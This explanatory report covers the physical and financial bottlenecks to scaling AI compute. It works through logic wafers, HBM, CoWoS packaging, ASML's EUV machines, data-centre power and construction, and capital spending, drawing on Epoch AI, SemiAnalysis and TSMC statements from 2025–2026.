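# What AI Scaling Depends On: Infrastructure, Standards and Capital

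## What scaling an AI system requires

AI scaling means training and running artificial intelligence models with more and more resources, above all computing power. Engineers measure computing power, or compute, in arithmetic operations. They use the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) for a job that ends, and the number of operations per second for a machine. To supply compute, companies have to make chips, attach memory to them, put up buildings, bring in electricity and raise money, usually well before any customer pays for the result.

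Developers want more compute because it has so far kept making models better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its overview *AI scaling* that using more compute, power and data in training has consistently improved performance. It is harder to say by how much. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

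Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. This takes a large but finite amount of compute. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and every request uses additional compute, so a developer that stopped training would still need chips to serve its existing models.

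Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it use extra compute on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer, a method that the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls "inference-time scaling". The gains have been particularly large on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI companies also often use a large part of their compute for research experiments. Training, inference and experiments can mostly use the same chips, so a shortage forces companies to choose between, for example, training a better model for next year and serving more users today.

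### From one accelerator to a data centre

The chip that does this work is an accelerator, which carries out an AI model's many simple multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known kind; Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium. An accelerator has one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and beside them stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed the dies with data. AI developers can't use a die without memory beside it. Advanced packaging binds the logic and memory into one unit, as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, explains.

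*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts the power draw of Nvidia's H100 chip at 700 watts and that of the later B200 at 1,000. Dozens of such chips sit in a rack, a cabinet with its own power supply, network links and cooling. A rack of Nvidia's training chips draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, according to Quartz (2026). A data centre holds rows of these racks, which produce so much heat that some of the cooling equipment has to sit outside, usually around the walls or on the roof. Epoch AI's analysts look for this equipment, and for backup generators, when they search satellite images for AI sites.

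Since almost everything in a data centre either uses electricity or carries away the resulting heat, the industry describes a site's size by its power. Epoch AI ranks sites by "IT power", the capacity that the computing hardware needs, while other figures cover the whole facility. A data centre typically draws about twice the combined rating of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because of overheads in the servers, the cluster and the building. At that ratio, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts of site capacity, and a gigawatt (a billion watts) supports roughly 700,000 of them.

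A real site comes out close to this. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which the AI developer Anthropic uses, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a capital cost of $35 billion, in Epoch AI's estimate. (Quartz gives a large AI campus "tens of thousands" of racks, which looks too high for now. At 130 kilowatts each, a gigawatt feeds fewer than 8,000.)

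New Carlisle runs largely on Amazon's own chips, so "700,000 H100s" is a conversion. The H100-equivalent expresses any stock of accelerators as the number of H100s with the same peak speed:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak performance of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. Counting chips alone can miss much of the growth in compute. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments from Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, grew by about 65% in units but about 100% in compute, because the mix shifted towards more powerful chips.

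The measure uses the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet, but a chip runs well below that speed when it has to wait for data. In November 2026 the organisation published an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute alone grew 2.6-fold.

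Scaling requires capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings rather than on running costs such as wages. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capex in 2025, 84% more than the year before, Quartz reports. How much compute a budget buys depends on price-performance, the amount of compute per dollar. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, describes Nvidia's planned B30A, which would deliver half the performance of the flagship B300 at half the price. A buyer with a fixed budget would get the same compute from either chip, but would need twice as many B30As. Chip prices exclude the servers, the network and the building. With those included, New Carlisle comes to about $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

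Lead time is the time between the decision to add capacity and its first use. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The full lead time is somewhat longer because the decision comes before construction starts.

### The scarcest input sets the total

Logic, memory, packaging, power and money are complements: more of one is worth little without more of the others. In the simplest form,

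usable chips = min(logic, memory, packaging, powered space, funding)

where each term is the number of chips that the input would allow if all the others were unlimited. To put unlike things into one unit, divide the amount available by what one chip takes: watts by watts per chip, dollars by dollars per chip, and so on. Economists call this a Leontief production function. Biologists know the same rule as Liebig's law of the minimum, under which a crop grows only as far as its scarcest nutrient permits.

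Take some invented numbers for a single year.

| Input | Chips it allows (millions) | Left over when 7 million run |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 10 | 3 |
| Memory | 8 | 1 |
| Packaging | 9 | 2 |
| Powered space | 7 | 0 |
| Funding | 12 | 5 |

Only 7 million chips run here because powered space is the binding constraint. Extra wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut logic dies) would not increase that number until powered space expands. Factories have enough memory to finish 8 million accelerators, so 1 million would sit in storage until there is power and space for them. This is one reason sales figures can overstate how many chips are running. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are ready for installation, and some of those are not yet online.

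If builders and utilities add power for another 2 million chips, the total rises by only 1 million, to 8 million, because memory becomes the limit. To run 10 million, the industry would need all three of these additions: power for 3 million more chips than it has at the start, memory for 2 million more and packaging for 1 million more.

In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took about 90% of the world's advanced-packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic production, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the growth of AI video. Chip designers that want more logic can try to outbid the makers of phones and laptops for factory time. They had almost no one left to outbid for packaging and HBM, so increasing output required new plants. Logic could still become a bottleneck, because the paper forecasts that the 12% share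 will rise considerably as the industry moves to the newer 3-nanometre process.

### Why the constraint moves

The minimum formula works for one moment, with every quantity fixed. Stretch it over years and it can go badly wrong. A teaching calculator from Stanford takes the minimum of growth rates instead of quantities: chip production grows 45% a year by default, energy capacity 15%, and so the supply of compute grows 15%. Yet the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Epoch AI found. A slow-growing input does not hold back the total while it has slack, and AI companies can take a larger share of the electricity that already exists. (The calculator's makers label it a toy, and they concede that its factors are not independent.)

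The amount of each input that a chip needs also changes. In Epoch AI's data, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power capacity every ten months. This implies that each watt supports more compute every year, so the power term in the formula rises even where nobody builds a new power line.

Scarcity causes much of this change by raising prices, which gives buyers a reason to economise and suppliers a reason to build more capacity. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This is consistent with scarcity, although part of the rise could come from designers putting more memory on each chip.

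Buyers economise first because they can do it fastest. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) goes as far as to call better software and system design the only viable way to serve more requests when silicon is finite. Over a few months that seems about right. How much relief such substitution brings depends on how strongly the inputs complement each other, which is also the condition that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets for calling anything a bottleneck. The minimum formula assumes the extreme case, with no substitution. A softer version, for just two inputs, would be

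output = 2 ÷ (1/chips + 1/power)

with both inputs starting at 1. Double the chips and leave power alone, and output rises by a third, perhaps because operators run more chips at a slower and thriftier speed. Under the minimum formula it would not have risen at all. But even an infinite number of chips would only double the output in the softer version, so power remains a bottleneck, only a less abrupt one.

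Suppliers' investment takes longer, and the wait differs by input. New packaging and memory capacity comes from factories with multiyear lead times, as *Measured from the feed* points out, so a shortage there can last longer than one that a new building would fix. By late 2025, *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) judged that the binding constraint was shifting from GPU supply towards power, cooling and grid access. It also calls communication between chips "the binding constraint" for very large models. Power limits how many chips can run, while slow links limit how much useful work each running chip does. Companies may also face different limits at the same time, with one having a powered hall but no chips and another having chips but nowhere to run them.

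Historians of technology call the part of a system that lags behind a "reverse salient", the term Thomas Hughes used in *Networks of power*, his 1983 history of electrification. A salient is a bulge in a battle line. Hughes recalled in an American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, that he took the image from a college lecture on Verdun. His example from electric lighting was the filament in Thomas Edison's lamps. Until filaments lasted longer, the whole system of generators and wires could not develop. Hughes preferred his term to "bottleneck", which he found "too rigid, too simple", because a front advances unevenly and sometimes falls back.

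Unlike the formula, the military image shows that progress in one place can create a shortage in another. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) describes how nineteenth-century shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron and put electric motors on board. Both changes disturbed the magnetic compass, which had worked well enough until then, and longer-range guns made each error in the reading matter more. Elmer Sperry and other inventors developed the gyrocompass in response, which magnetic fields do not affect. Similarly, the blog Rough Type observed that refrigeration had long been considered a solved problem until the heat of computer processors made it a reverse salient again.

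### Limits on growth and conditions that speed it up

Hughes counted investment banks and regulators among the components of the electricity system, alongside turbines and high-voltage lines. They belong on that list, although a lack of financing or common standards affects a system differently from a lack of power. A chip can't run without power. If a loan or a common technical standard is missing, the chips already in place keep running, but adding more becomes slower or more expensive.

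In the early twentieth century, Chicago had a single consolidated electricity system with a few large stations and low costs, while Greater London had 65 utilities, 49 types of supply system, 10 frequencies and 24 distribution voltages. A Londoner might use one kind of electricity at home and another at the office. Hughes attributes London's lag to a series of laws, beginning in 1882, that protected local governments and kept electricity systems inside old parish and county boundaries, rather than to British engineers or equipment. Londoners still had electric light, but they paid more for it and used less. An interface standard, a shared specification that lets parts or programs from different makers work together, removes the costs of this kind of incompatibility. It also makes substitution easier, since a buyer whose software runs on several makes of chip can switch when one sells out.

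Credit is harder to classify because it affects both how much a company can spend and when. A company cannot spend money that it neither has nor can borrow, so funding belongs in the minimum formula. But borrowing also lets a company buy this year what its earnings would cover only later. In the invented example, where funding already allows 12 million chips, another loan would not increase the number of chips in use this year. If the company spends the loan on a substation, the power limit rises once the lead time has passed.

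In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Two months later its case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute for the leading developers. These can both be true as long as savings and outside money cover the shortfall. The more of it the companies borrow, the more lenders' terms affect how fast they can build the next data centres.

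## Making AI chips: logic, memory and packaging

Every company that uses AI accelerators depends on a few manufacturers to make them. The Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Chip factories, or fabs, use those machines to make logic and memory dies, packaging plants join the dies together, and server makers fit the finished chips into racks. Epoch AI has estimated how long before shipment an AI chip's dies are made and packaged.

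| Step | Main suppliers | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Long before, when a fab installs its tools |
| Logic wafers | TSMC; far behind it, Samsung and Intel | About 16 weeks before the chip ships |
| HBM stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | At least 8 weeks before |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC; also ASE, Amkor and Intel | About 8 weeks before |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | After the chip ships |

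These lags apply to existing factories. A chip that ships at the end of December started as a blank wafer in early September, so a company that got extra factory time today would still wait about four months for the chips.

### From the lithography machine to the rack

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on a wafer, and chemical steps then turn the pattern into a layer of transistors or wires. A modern chip has dozens of these layers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints finer lines than the deep ultraviolet light of older machines because its wavelength is much shorter. Fabs use EUV for the finest layers and the older machines for the rest. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), it earned €4.1 billion from 17 of them in the third quarter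 of 2026. That is about €240 million per machine.

Most AI chip designers own no fabs. They send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer that Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's advanced logic production. Names such as "3-nanometre" refer to a generation of manufacturing process and no longer correspond to any particular length on the chip.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach mass production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026). The total is three to five years, compared with less than two for a large data centre. A new process generation takes longer. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei put the time from development to volume production at five to seven years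 for A14, the company's next generation.

Memory makers build high-bandwidth memory by thinning memory dies, stacking eight or twelve of them and connecting them through tiny vertical holes filled with metal. Packaging plants then combine the stacks with logic dies. In TSMC's method, CoWoS, the logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with fine wiring. The interposer sits on the base of the package. Intel's rival method, EMIB, uses small silicon bridges between neighbouring dies instead of a full interposer.

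Server makers need other scarce parts besides accelerators. A rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation that started to replace Blackwell in 2026, also holds Vera processors, each with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, up from 512 in the previous generation. TSMC makes the Vera processor and Nvidia's newest switch chip on the same 3-nanometre process as Rubin, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an article from the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis. Each rack therefore uses 3-nanometre capacity for much more than its accelerators.

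### Packaging and memory as the limits in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) together used over 90% of packaging and HBM but about 12% of advanced logic.

Epoch AI estimated the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from 3- to 5-nanometre chips by estimated wafer prices, then scaling the result up to include TSMC's competitors, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For HBM, it started from Micron's figures for the size of the market ($18 billion in 2024, $35 billion in 2025) and arrived at $31.6 billion. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI used estimates from SemiWiki and the market researcher TrendForce to arrive at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. It adjusted each total to cover the months when factories were working on chips for 2025, which for logic were roughly September 2024 to August 2025.

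To calculate demand, Epoch AI multiplied the estimated sales of each chip by the silicon, packaging and memory that one unit needs, and allowed for defective parts and for stock that Nvidia and AMD had built up. Nearly all of these quantities are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each a range, drew values at random many times and reported the median share. It inferred unit sales from revenue. It also left out any stock at Google and Amazon, so it probably underestimated their use of HBM. Such errors could move the shares by several percentage points, but they are very unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 90%.

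To double their output, the four designers would have needed 24% of the supply of advanced logic but more than 180% of the supply of packaging and HBM. Epoch AI therefore concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year.

AI companies' 90% share of HBM is weak evidence of a shortage, because HBM has few uses outside accelerators and they would take nearly all of it even in a glut. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* reports more direct evidence from Micron, which suggested that it could supply only around half to two-thirds of the demand it expected from key customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in early 2025 that packaging capacity had quadrupled in under two years and was still a bottleneck.

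The figure for logic is an average over three process generations, but most AI chips of 2025 came from the 4- and 5-nanometre lines. A particular line could therefore have run short even though the overall share was only 12 per cent.

### The move to 3 nanometres

That shortage came in 2026, when the main accelerator families were all using TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Nvidia adopted it for Rubin and Amazon for Trainium3, while Google, which had started using it in 2025, greatly increased its TPU orders. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek were already using the process for phone chips. In Chiam and colleagues' model, AI accounts for just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting accelerators, their host processors and network chips. At 86%, buying out the remaining customers would add only about a sixth to the AI supply, so logic would be in almost the same position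 as packaging was in 2025.

Chiam and colleagues trace the shortage to cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that hold a fab's machines. TSMC had too little space for new equipment because its capital expenditure passed its previous peak only in 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. With lead times of three to five years, much of that spending will produce no chips before 2028. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for about two years from March 2026.

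In the meantime the company has been getting more out of the buildings it has. It is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work and letting fabs for different processes share steps. New fabs come on top of this. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, a Taiwanese report on TSMC's October results, gives the dates at which they should reach mass production: the first half of 2027 for one in Tainan, the third quarter of 2027 for Arizona, the first half of 2028 for a second in Tainan, and 2028 for Japan. TSMC usually stops adding much capacity to a process once it has reached its target, and it made an exception here because demand had exceeded its expectations. (The second Tainan fab would go from announcement to mass production in under two years, well inside Wei's own rule. Perhaps the site or the building was already well advanced.)

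TSMC's results for 2026 show how quickly the 3-nanometre process grew.

| Share of TSMC's wafer revenue | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometre | none | 3% | 8% |
| 3-nanometre | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 5-nanometre | 36% | 33% | 28% |

The first-quarter figures come from 周 (2026), *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, and the third-quarter figures from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. TSMC's total revenue also rose by about 30% over the same six months, so its 3-nanometre revenue must have grown by roughly 70%. Higher prices may account for some of that, but Wei said in July that TSMC does not raise prices suddenly, so most of the growth probably came from extra output. The conversions therefore seem to have helped more than you would expect from a fixed stock of cleanrooms.

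Whether AI takes 60% is harder to check. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026) reports that high-performance computing, the category that contains AI chips, made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter. That figure covers every process and includes non-AI products, so it agrees with the SemiAnalysis model only in direction. Phone revenue grew by 10% in the same quarter, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that AI is crowding out phone chips, because phone makers may have moved to the new 2-nanometre process, as the model assumed many would. Revenue from that process grew by about $2.5 billion, which could account for the roughly $1 billion growth in phone revenue.

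TSMC agreed in January that logic was the constraint. When an investor asked whether electricity would hold back AI, management answered that the large cloud companies had planned their power five or six years ahead and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck, according to the summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The claim about wafers deserves more weight than the claim about power, because a chipmaker knows about its customers' power problems only indirectly.

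### Did packaging ease?

Chiam and colleagues called packaging "tight but easing" in March. They argued that TSMC plans its packaging around the number of 3-nanometre wafers it can make, since packaging lines without wafers would stand idle. They also argued that customers had alternatives. Nvidia had Amkor package some of its chips for China, and Amazon and Google were adopting Intel's EMIB packaging to different degrees. Packaging capacity had also grown far faster than logic capacity. Outside estimates used by Epoch AI put CoWoS packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Tom's Hardware reported that TrendForce projected 120,000 to 130,000 by the end of 2026.

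Four months later, on the July call, Wei contradicted the "easing", saying packaging was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth". He was answering a question about Intel's competing product, so he had a reason to sound relaxed about a rival, but much less reason to volunteer that his own company was holding its customers back. NOWnews reports that in October he again said CoWoS supply fell short of demand despite large increases every year.

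The SemiAnalysis argument may explain the reversal. If TSMC sizes its packaging to its expected wafer output and then gets more wafers than expected from converted tools, packaging becomes scarce again. The bottleneck therefore alternates between wafer production and packaging, and by late 2026 neither seems to have had much spare capacity. TSMC's statement should carry more weight on this point than an outside model, because TSMC knows its own order book and SemiAnalysis has to estimate it.

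Packages are also getting larger. TSMC makes them at 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it plans 14 times for 2028, with room for 20 HBM stacks, according to 周. A round wafer fits fewer than 15 interposers at the current size and fewer than 6 at the planned size. Each larger package provides more compute, so compute per wafer need not fall, but larger rectangles waste more space at the wafer's edge. Square panels, which TSMC is developing as a successor, are attractive partly because they reduce this waste.

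Intel may ease the shortage sooner. It told investors in July that it was preparing to produce EMIB-T, a new version of its EMIB packaging technology, in volume for customers' 2027 products, as Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports. When an analyst asked in October whether TSMC would help customers whom Intel could not supply, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, hinted that it would but did not say where the capacity would come from.

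### Why HBM takes so much silicon

HBM and the ordinary memory in phones, laptops and servers are both DRAM, and the same companies make them on the same kind of wafer. But Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer as a gigabit of ordinary memory, and nearly four times as much in the new generation, HBM4. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon gave Tom's Hardware a similar range.

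An HBM die holds fewer bits per square millimetre than an ordinary DRAM die because it uses part of its area for vertical connections and a much wider interface. Stacking then wastes some good dies, because one bad layer or joint can ruin the whole stack. If each layer succeeded 98% of the time (an invented figure), 85% of eight-layer stacks would work but only 78% of twelve-layer ones. Google and Amazon are both moving from eight layers to twelve. Customers are also asking for speeds that memory makers struggle to reach at acceptable yields. Nvidia wants about 11 gigabits per second from each connection in HBM4, and Micron was behind SK Hynix and Samsung on this in March.

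The SemiAnalysis figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of all DRAM bits in 2026. Because HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, that 9% takes more than a fifth of the wafers. So when a memory maker moves a production line to HBM, total memory supply falls and buyers of ordinary DRAM pay more.

Buyers are paying much more for memory. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reports that Samsung expected its third-quarter operating profit to rise more than 780% from a year earlier. Wei joked on TSMC's July call that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 67.7%. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, estimated in March that memory would account for 30% of the technology giants' capital expenditure in 2026, according to the brokerage platform Longport.

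A memory shortage caused largely by AI demand has raised the price of ordinary memory and weakened memory makers' incentive to move wafers to HBM. HBM used to earn much better margins, but by March ordinary memory earned nearly as much as HBM did under existing contracts, or even more. Chiam and colleagues therefore expect AI companies to have to pay more for additional HBM when they negotiate prices for 2027.

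### When the memory shortage ends

Micron said around the start of 2026 that tight supply could last beyond that year. The following October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that its big customers at the leading edge expect demand for their products to exceed supply "through at least 2028". ASML's customers include the memory makers, who accounted for 46% of its machine sales that quarter. These companies profit from scarcity and benefit when customers believe it will last, but they are also spending money on the expectation that it will.

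Memory makers were slow to expand because they had lost money in past busts. The latest in a long series of booms and busts ended in a 2023 glut that left SK Hynix, Samsung's chip business and Micron with large losses. A new fab needs customers for many years, and Ben Bajarin of Creative Strategies told Tom's Hardware that chip companies "don't want to be stuck" with capacity they cannot use seven or eight years later. Rasgon put chip executives' real visibility of demand at "precisely zero". Orders are an unreliable guide to demand because buyers tend to order the same part twice when it is scarce and cancel later.

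Memory makers are now expanding, so Bajarin's remark that "nobody's scaling up" no longer holds. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects its sales to memory makers to rise by about 75% in 2026. According to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a record of ASML's July call, these companies are adding capacity for both HBM and ordinary memory, and their newer processes use EUV for more layers. Their earlier caution explains why the shortage became so severe, but it is now a weaker reason to expect the shortage to continue. Even so, equipment that arrives in 2026 still needs a finished cleanroom and time to reach full output.

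### Moving wafers from phones to AI

If nobody can build a fab in time, AI companies can still take capacity from someone else. Phones are the obvious source, because dearer memory raises their price and lowers demand for them. Chiam and colleagues put the phone industry's 3-nanometre wafers at 437,000 in 2026 and worked out what a part of these would yield:

25% × 437,000 ≈ 109,000 wafers ≈ 0.7 million Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million TPUv7s

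That is only about six Rubins per wafer, but the total is large. Epoch AI estimates that Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, so 1.5 million would be nearly two more quarters of shipments at that rate. The authors call 25% an extreme case. With 5% of the phone wafers, TSMC could make about 100,000 more Rubins.

All of these chips need memory and packaging. Each Rubin carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 0.7 million of them need about 1.6 billion gigabits. HBM takes three to four times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM per gigabit, so memory makers would have to give up between 5 and 6.5 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM to make it. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10% fall in shipments of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free 11 billion gigabits, which on paper is more than enough.

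Chiam and colleagues think that memory makers' plans for 2026 already assume a 10–15% fall in consumer shipments, so the bits freed by such a fall would not be spare. Using that capacity for HBM would also require stacking equipment and a price that beats ordinary memory. The article makes the gain from a deeper slump look rather too large. A 25% fall would free bits equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, but these are bits of ordinary memory. The same wafers would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM, or 20–27% of that demand.

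Packaging is the harder part, because phone chips do not use CoWoS and a cancelled phone order therefore frees no CoWoS capacity. If packaging already limits TSMC's customers, as Wei said in July, extra logic wafers would at first produce a backlog of unpackaged dies. TSMC, Amkor or Intel would have to add packaging capacity at the same time.

### How many gigawatts the EUV machines allow

In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel argued that after logic and memory fabs catch up, the final limit will be ASML. A summary of the interview, *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), gives his ratio of 3.5 of ASML's EUV machines per gigawatt of AI chips. Another summary, *dylan patel the single biggest bottleneck to scaling ai compute*, lists the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips: about 55,000 at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres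 and 170,000 of DRAM.

The ratio looks high next to the machines' rated speed. ASML's current model processes 230 wafers an hour, or about 2 million exposures a year if it never stops. Suppose that each logic wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and each memory wafer 5. A gigawatt then takes

61,000 × 20 + 170,000 × 5 ≈ 2.1 million exposures

which is roughly one machine's work for a year. Patel's 3.5 would mean that machines achieve less than a third of their rated output. Real fabs do fall well short of it, because they stop for maintenance and often expose wafers for longer to get cleaner patterns, but the true ratio could easily be lower than 3.5. A lower ratio would raise every ceiling below.

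Patel's figures for ASML's output are closer to the company's own. He gave about 70 machines for 2026, 80 for 2027 and slightly over 100 by the end of the decade. ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 machines in 2026, with a 30% increase planned for 2027 and another 30% under study for 2028. These are standard "low-NA" machines. ASML also sells a few of a newer type that prints finer detail. It sold 17 low-NA machines in the third quarter, a rate of 68 a year. Patel's estimate for 2026 was therefore slightly high, and ASML could pass 100 machines in 2028, about two years before he expected.

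The table divides these numbers by 3.5, as if every machine made only AI chips.

| Year | EUV machines | Gigawatts a year that they add | Running total since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (shipped) | 44 | 13 | 13 |
| 2026 (expected) | 65 | 19 | 31 |
| 2027 (planned) | 85 | 24 | 55 |
| 2028 (under study) | 110 | 31 | 87 |

The last column matters most because EUV machines work for many years, so the 65 machines of 2026 add to fabs' existing annual capacity. Machines from before 2025 add further capacity, but AI gets only part of the fleet because phones, PCs and ordinary memory also need EUV.

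AI's present needs are much smaller than these ceilings. If non-AI chips make up about 40% of 3-nanometre output, and phones alone take 437,000 wafers, then at least 650,000 wafers must go to AI. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is about 12 gigawatts a year, which would take 42 EUV machines by Patel's ratio. Blackwell, which TSMC makes on an older process, adds to the number of machines needed, but the total is still modest compared with a fleet that grew by over 100 machines in 2025 and 2026. EUV does not appear to be the binding constraint in 2026, which fits the SemiAnalysis finding that TSMC lacked cleanrooms.

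It could become one later. ASML said in October that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and it is looking for ways to go beyond the second 30%. It has some room to do so, because the increases it has announced need no new cleanrooms of its own, according to StatementDog. A model due in early 2027 will process 260 wafers an hour, which would lower Patel's ratio from 3.5 to about 3.1. ASML also sells upgrades that speed up installed machines, which adds capacity faster than building a new fab.

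If half of the machines delivered from 2025 to 2028 were used for AI, they could make about 43 gigawatts of new chips a year by Patel's ratio, between three and four times the rough figure for 2026. The machines delivered in 2028 would not reach full output until 2029 or later, because fabs would first have to install them and ramp up production.

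## Powering and building data centres

TSMC's 3-nanometre lines produce enough AI chips each year to draw roughly 12 gigawatts of power, which would fill a one-gigawatt data centre every month. Each site needs land, permits, a substation, cooling and electricians. Builders can put up the buildings in about two years, but getting enough electricity to them can take much longer.

### From bare land to switch-on

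A developer starts by securing a site, permission to build on it and a promise of electricity. The industry calls the wait for electricity "speed to power", and *Curate* (2026), a consultation by Britain's energy regulator Ofgem, describes it as a significant constraint on data centres worldwide. The network company studies whether its lines can carry the extra load, then builds a substation and often new lines. Transformers in the substation lower the voltage from the long-distance lines to a level the site can use. The developer also needs environmental permits, mainly for the exhaust from backup generators and gas turbines.

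Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* follows the construction of the Indiana site through satellite images, permits and press reports. Contractors began clearing land in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were running 16 months later. Nine more were running by March 2026, which brought the site to 910 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.1 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. The eighteenth building probably began operating in October. Amazon had started preparing the ground for 14 more earlier that year, and Epoch AI expects them to open in March 2028.

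A data centre still needs a lot of work after its roof is finished. At New Carlisle, crews took another six to nine months to install generators, cooling and racks and then test everything. Amazon saved some of this work by cooling the halls with outside air. This timing is approximate because Epoch AI often has to infer from a building's appearance whether the chips inside are on.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) gives lead times for most ways to power such a site.

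| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Land and permits, for a large off-grid solar site | 1–2 years |
| Land clearing to first working halls, at New Carlisle | 16 months |
| Small gas turbines, order to operation | 18–24 months |
| Large gas plant, order to operation | 36–48 months |
| New transformers and transmission lines | Can take years |
| New solar farm with a grid connection | 5–7 years |

Several of these steps run in parallel, so the opening date depends on the slowest. That is usually the grid connection, especially where it needs new transmission lines, because these cross other people's land. Epoch AI mentions one line that needed approval from 1,700 landowners.

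Labour limits how many buildings a contractor can fit out at once. Most fit-out work is electrical and mechanical, and an American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. Higher wages can therefore draw electricians from other projects much faster than the trade can train new ones. Opening a campus in batches helps, because a crew that finishes one building can move to the next. Amazon managed about one building a month at New Carlisle between June 2025 and March 2026, so labour shortages did not stop construction there. But this is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because Amazon is rich enough to outbid nearby projects for electricians, and dozens of sites are hiring at the same time.

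### The largest sites and their growth

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, the Memphis site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as the world's largest AI data centre, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power. New Carlisle had 1,037 megawatts, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824, and Meta's Prometheus had 676. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database totalled 15.7 gigawatts. Most of the large sites are in the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters there as of May 2025, and all of Europe's major publicly reported sites together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

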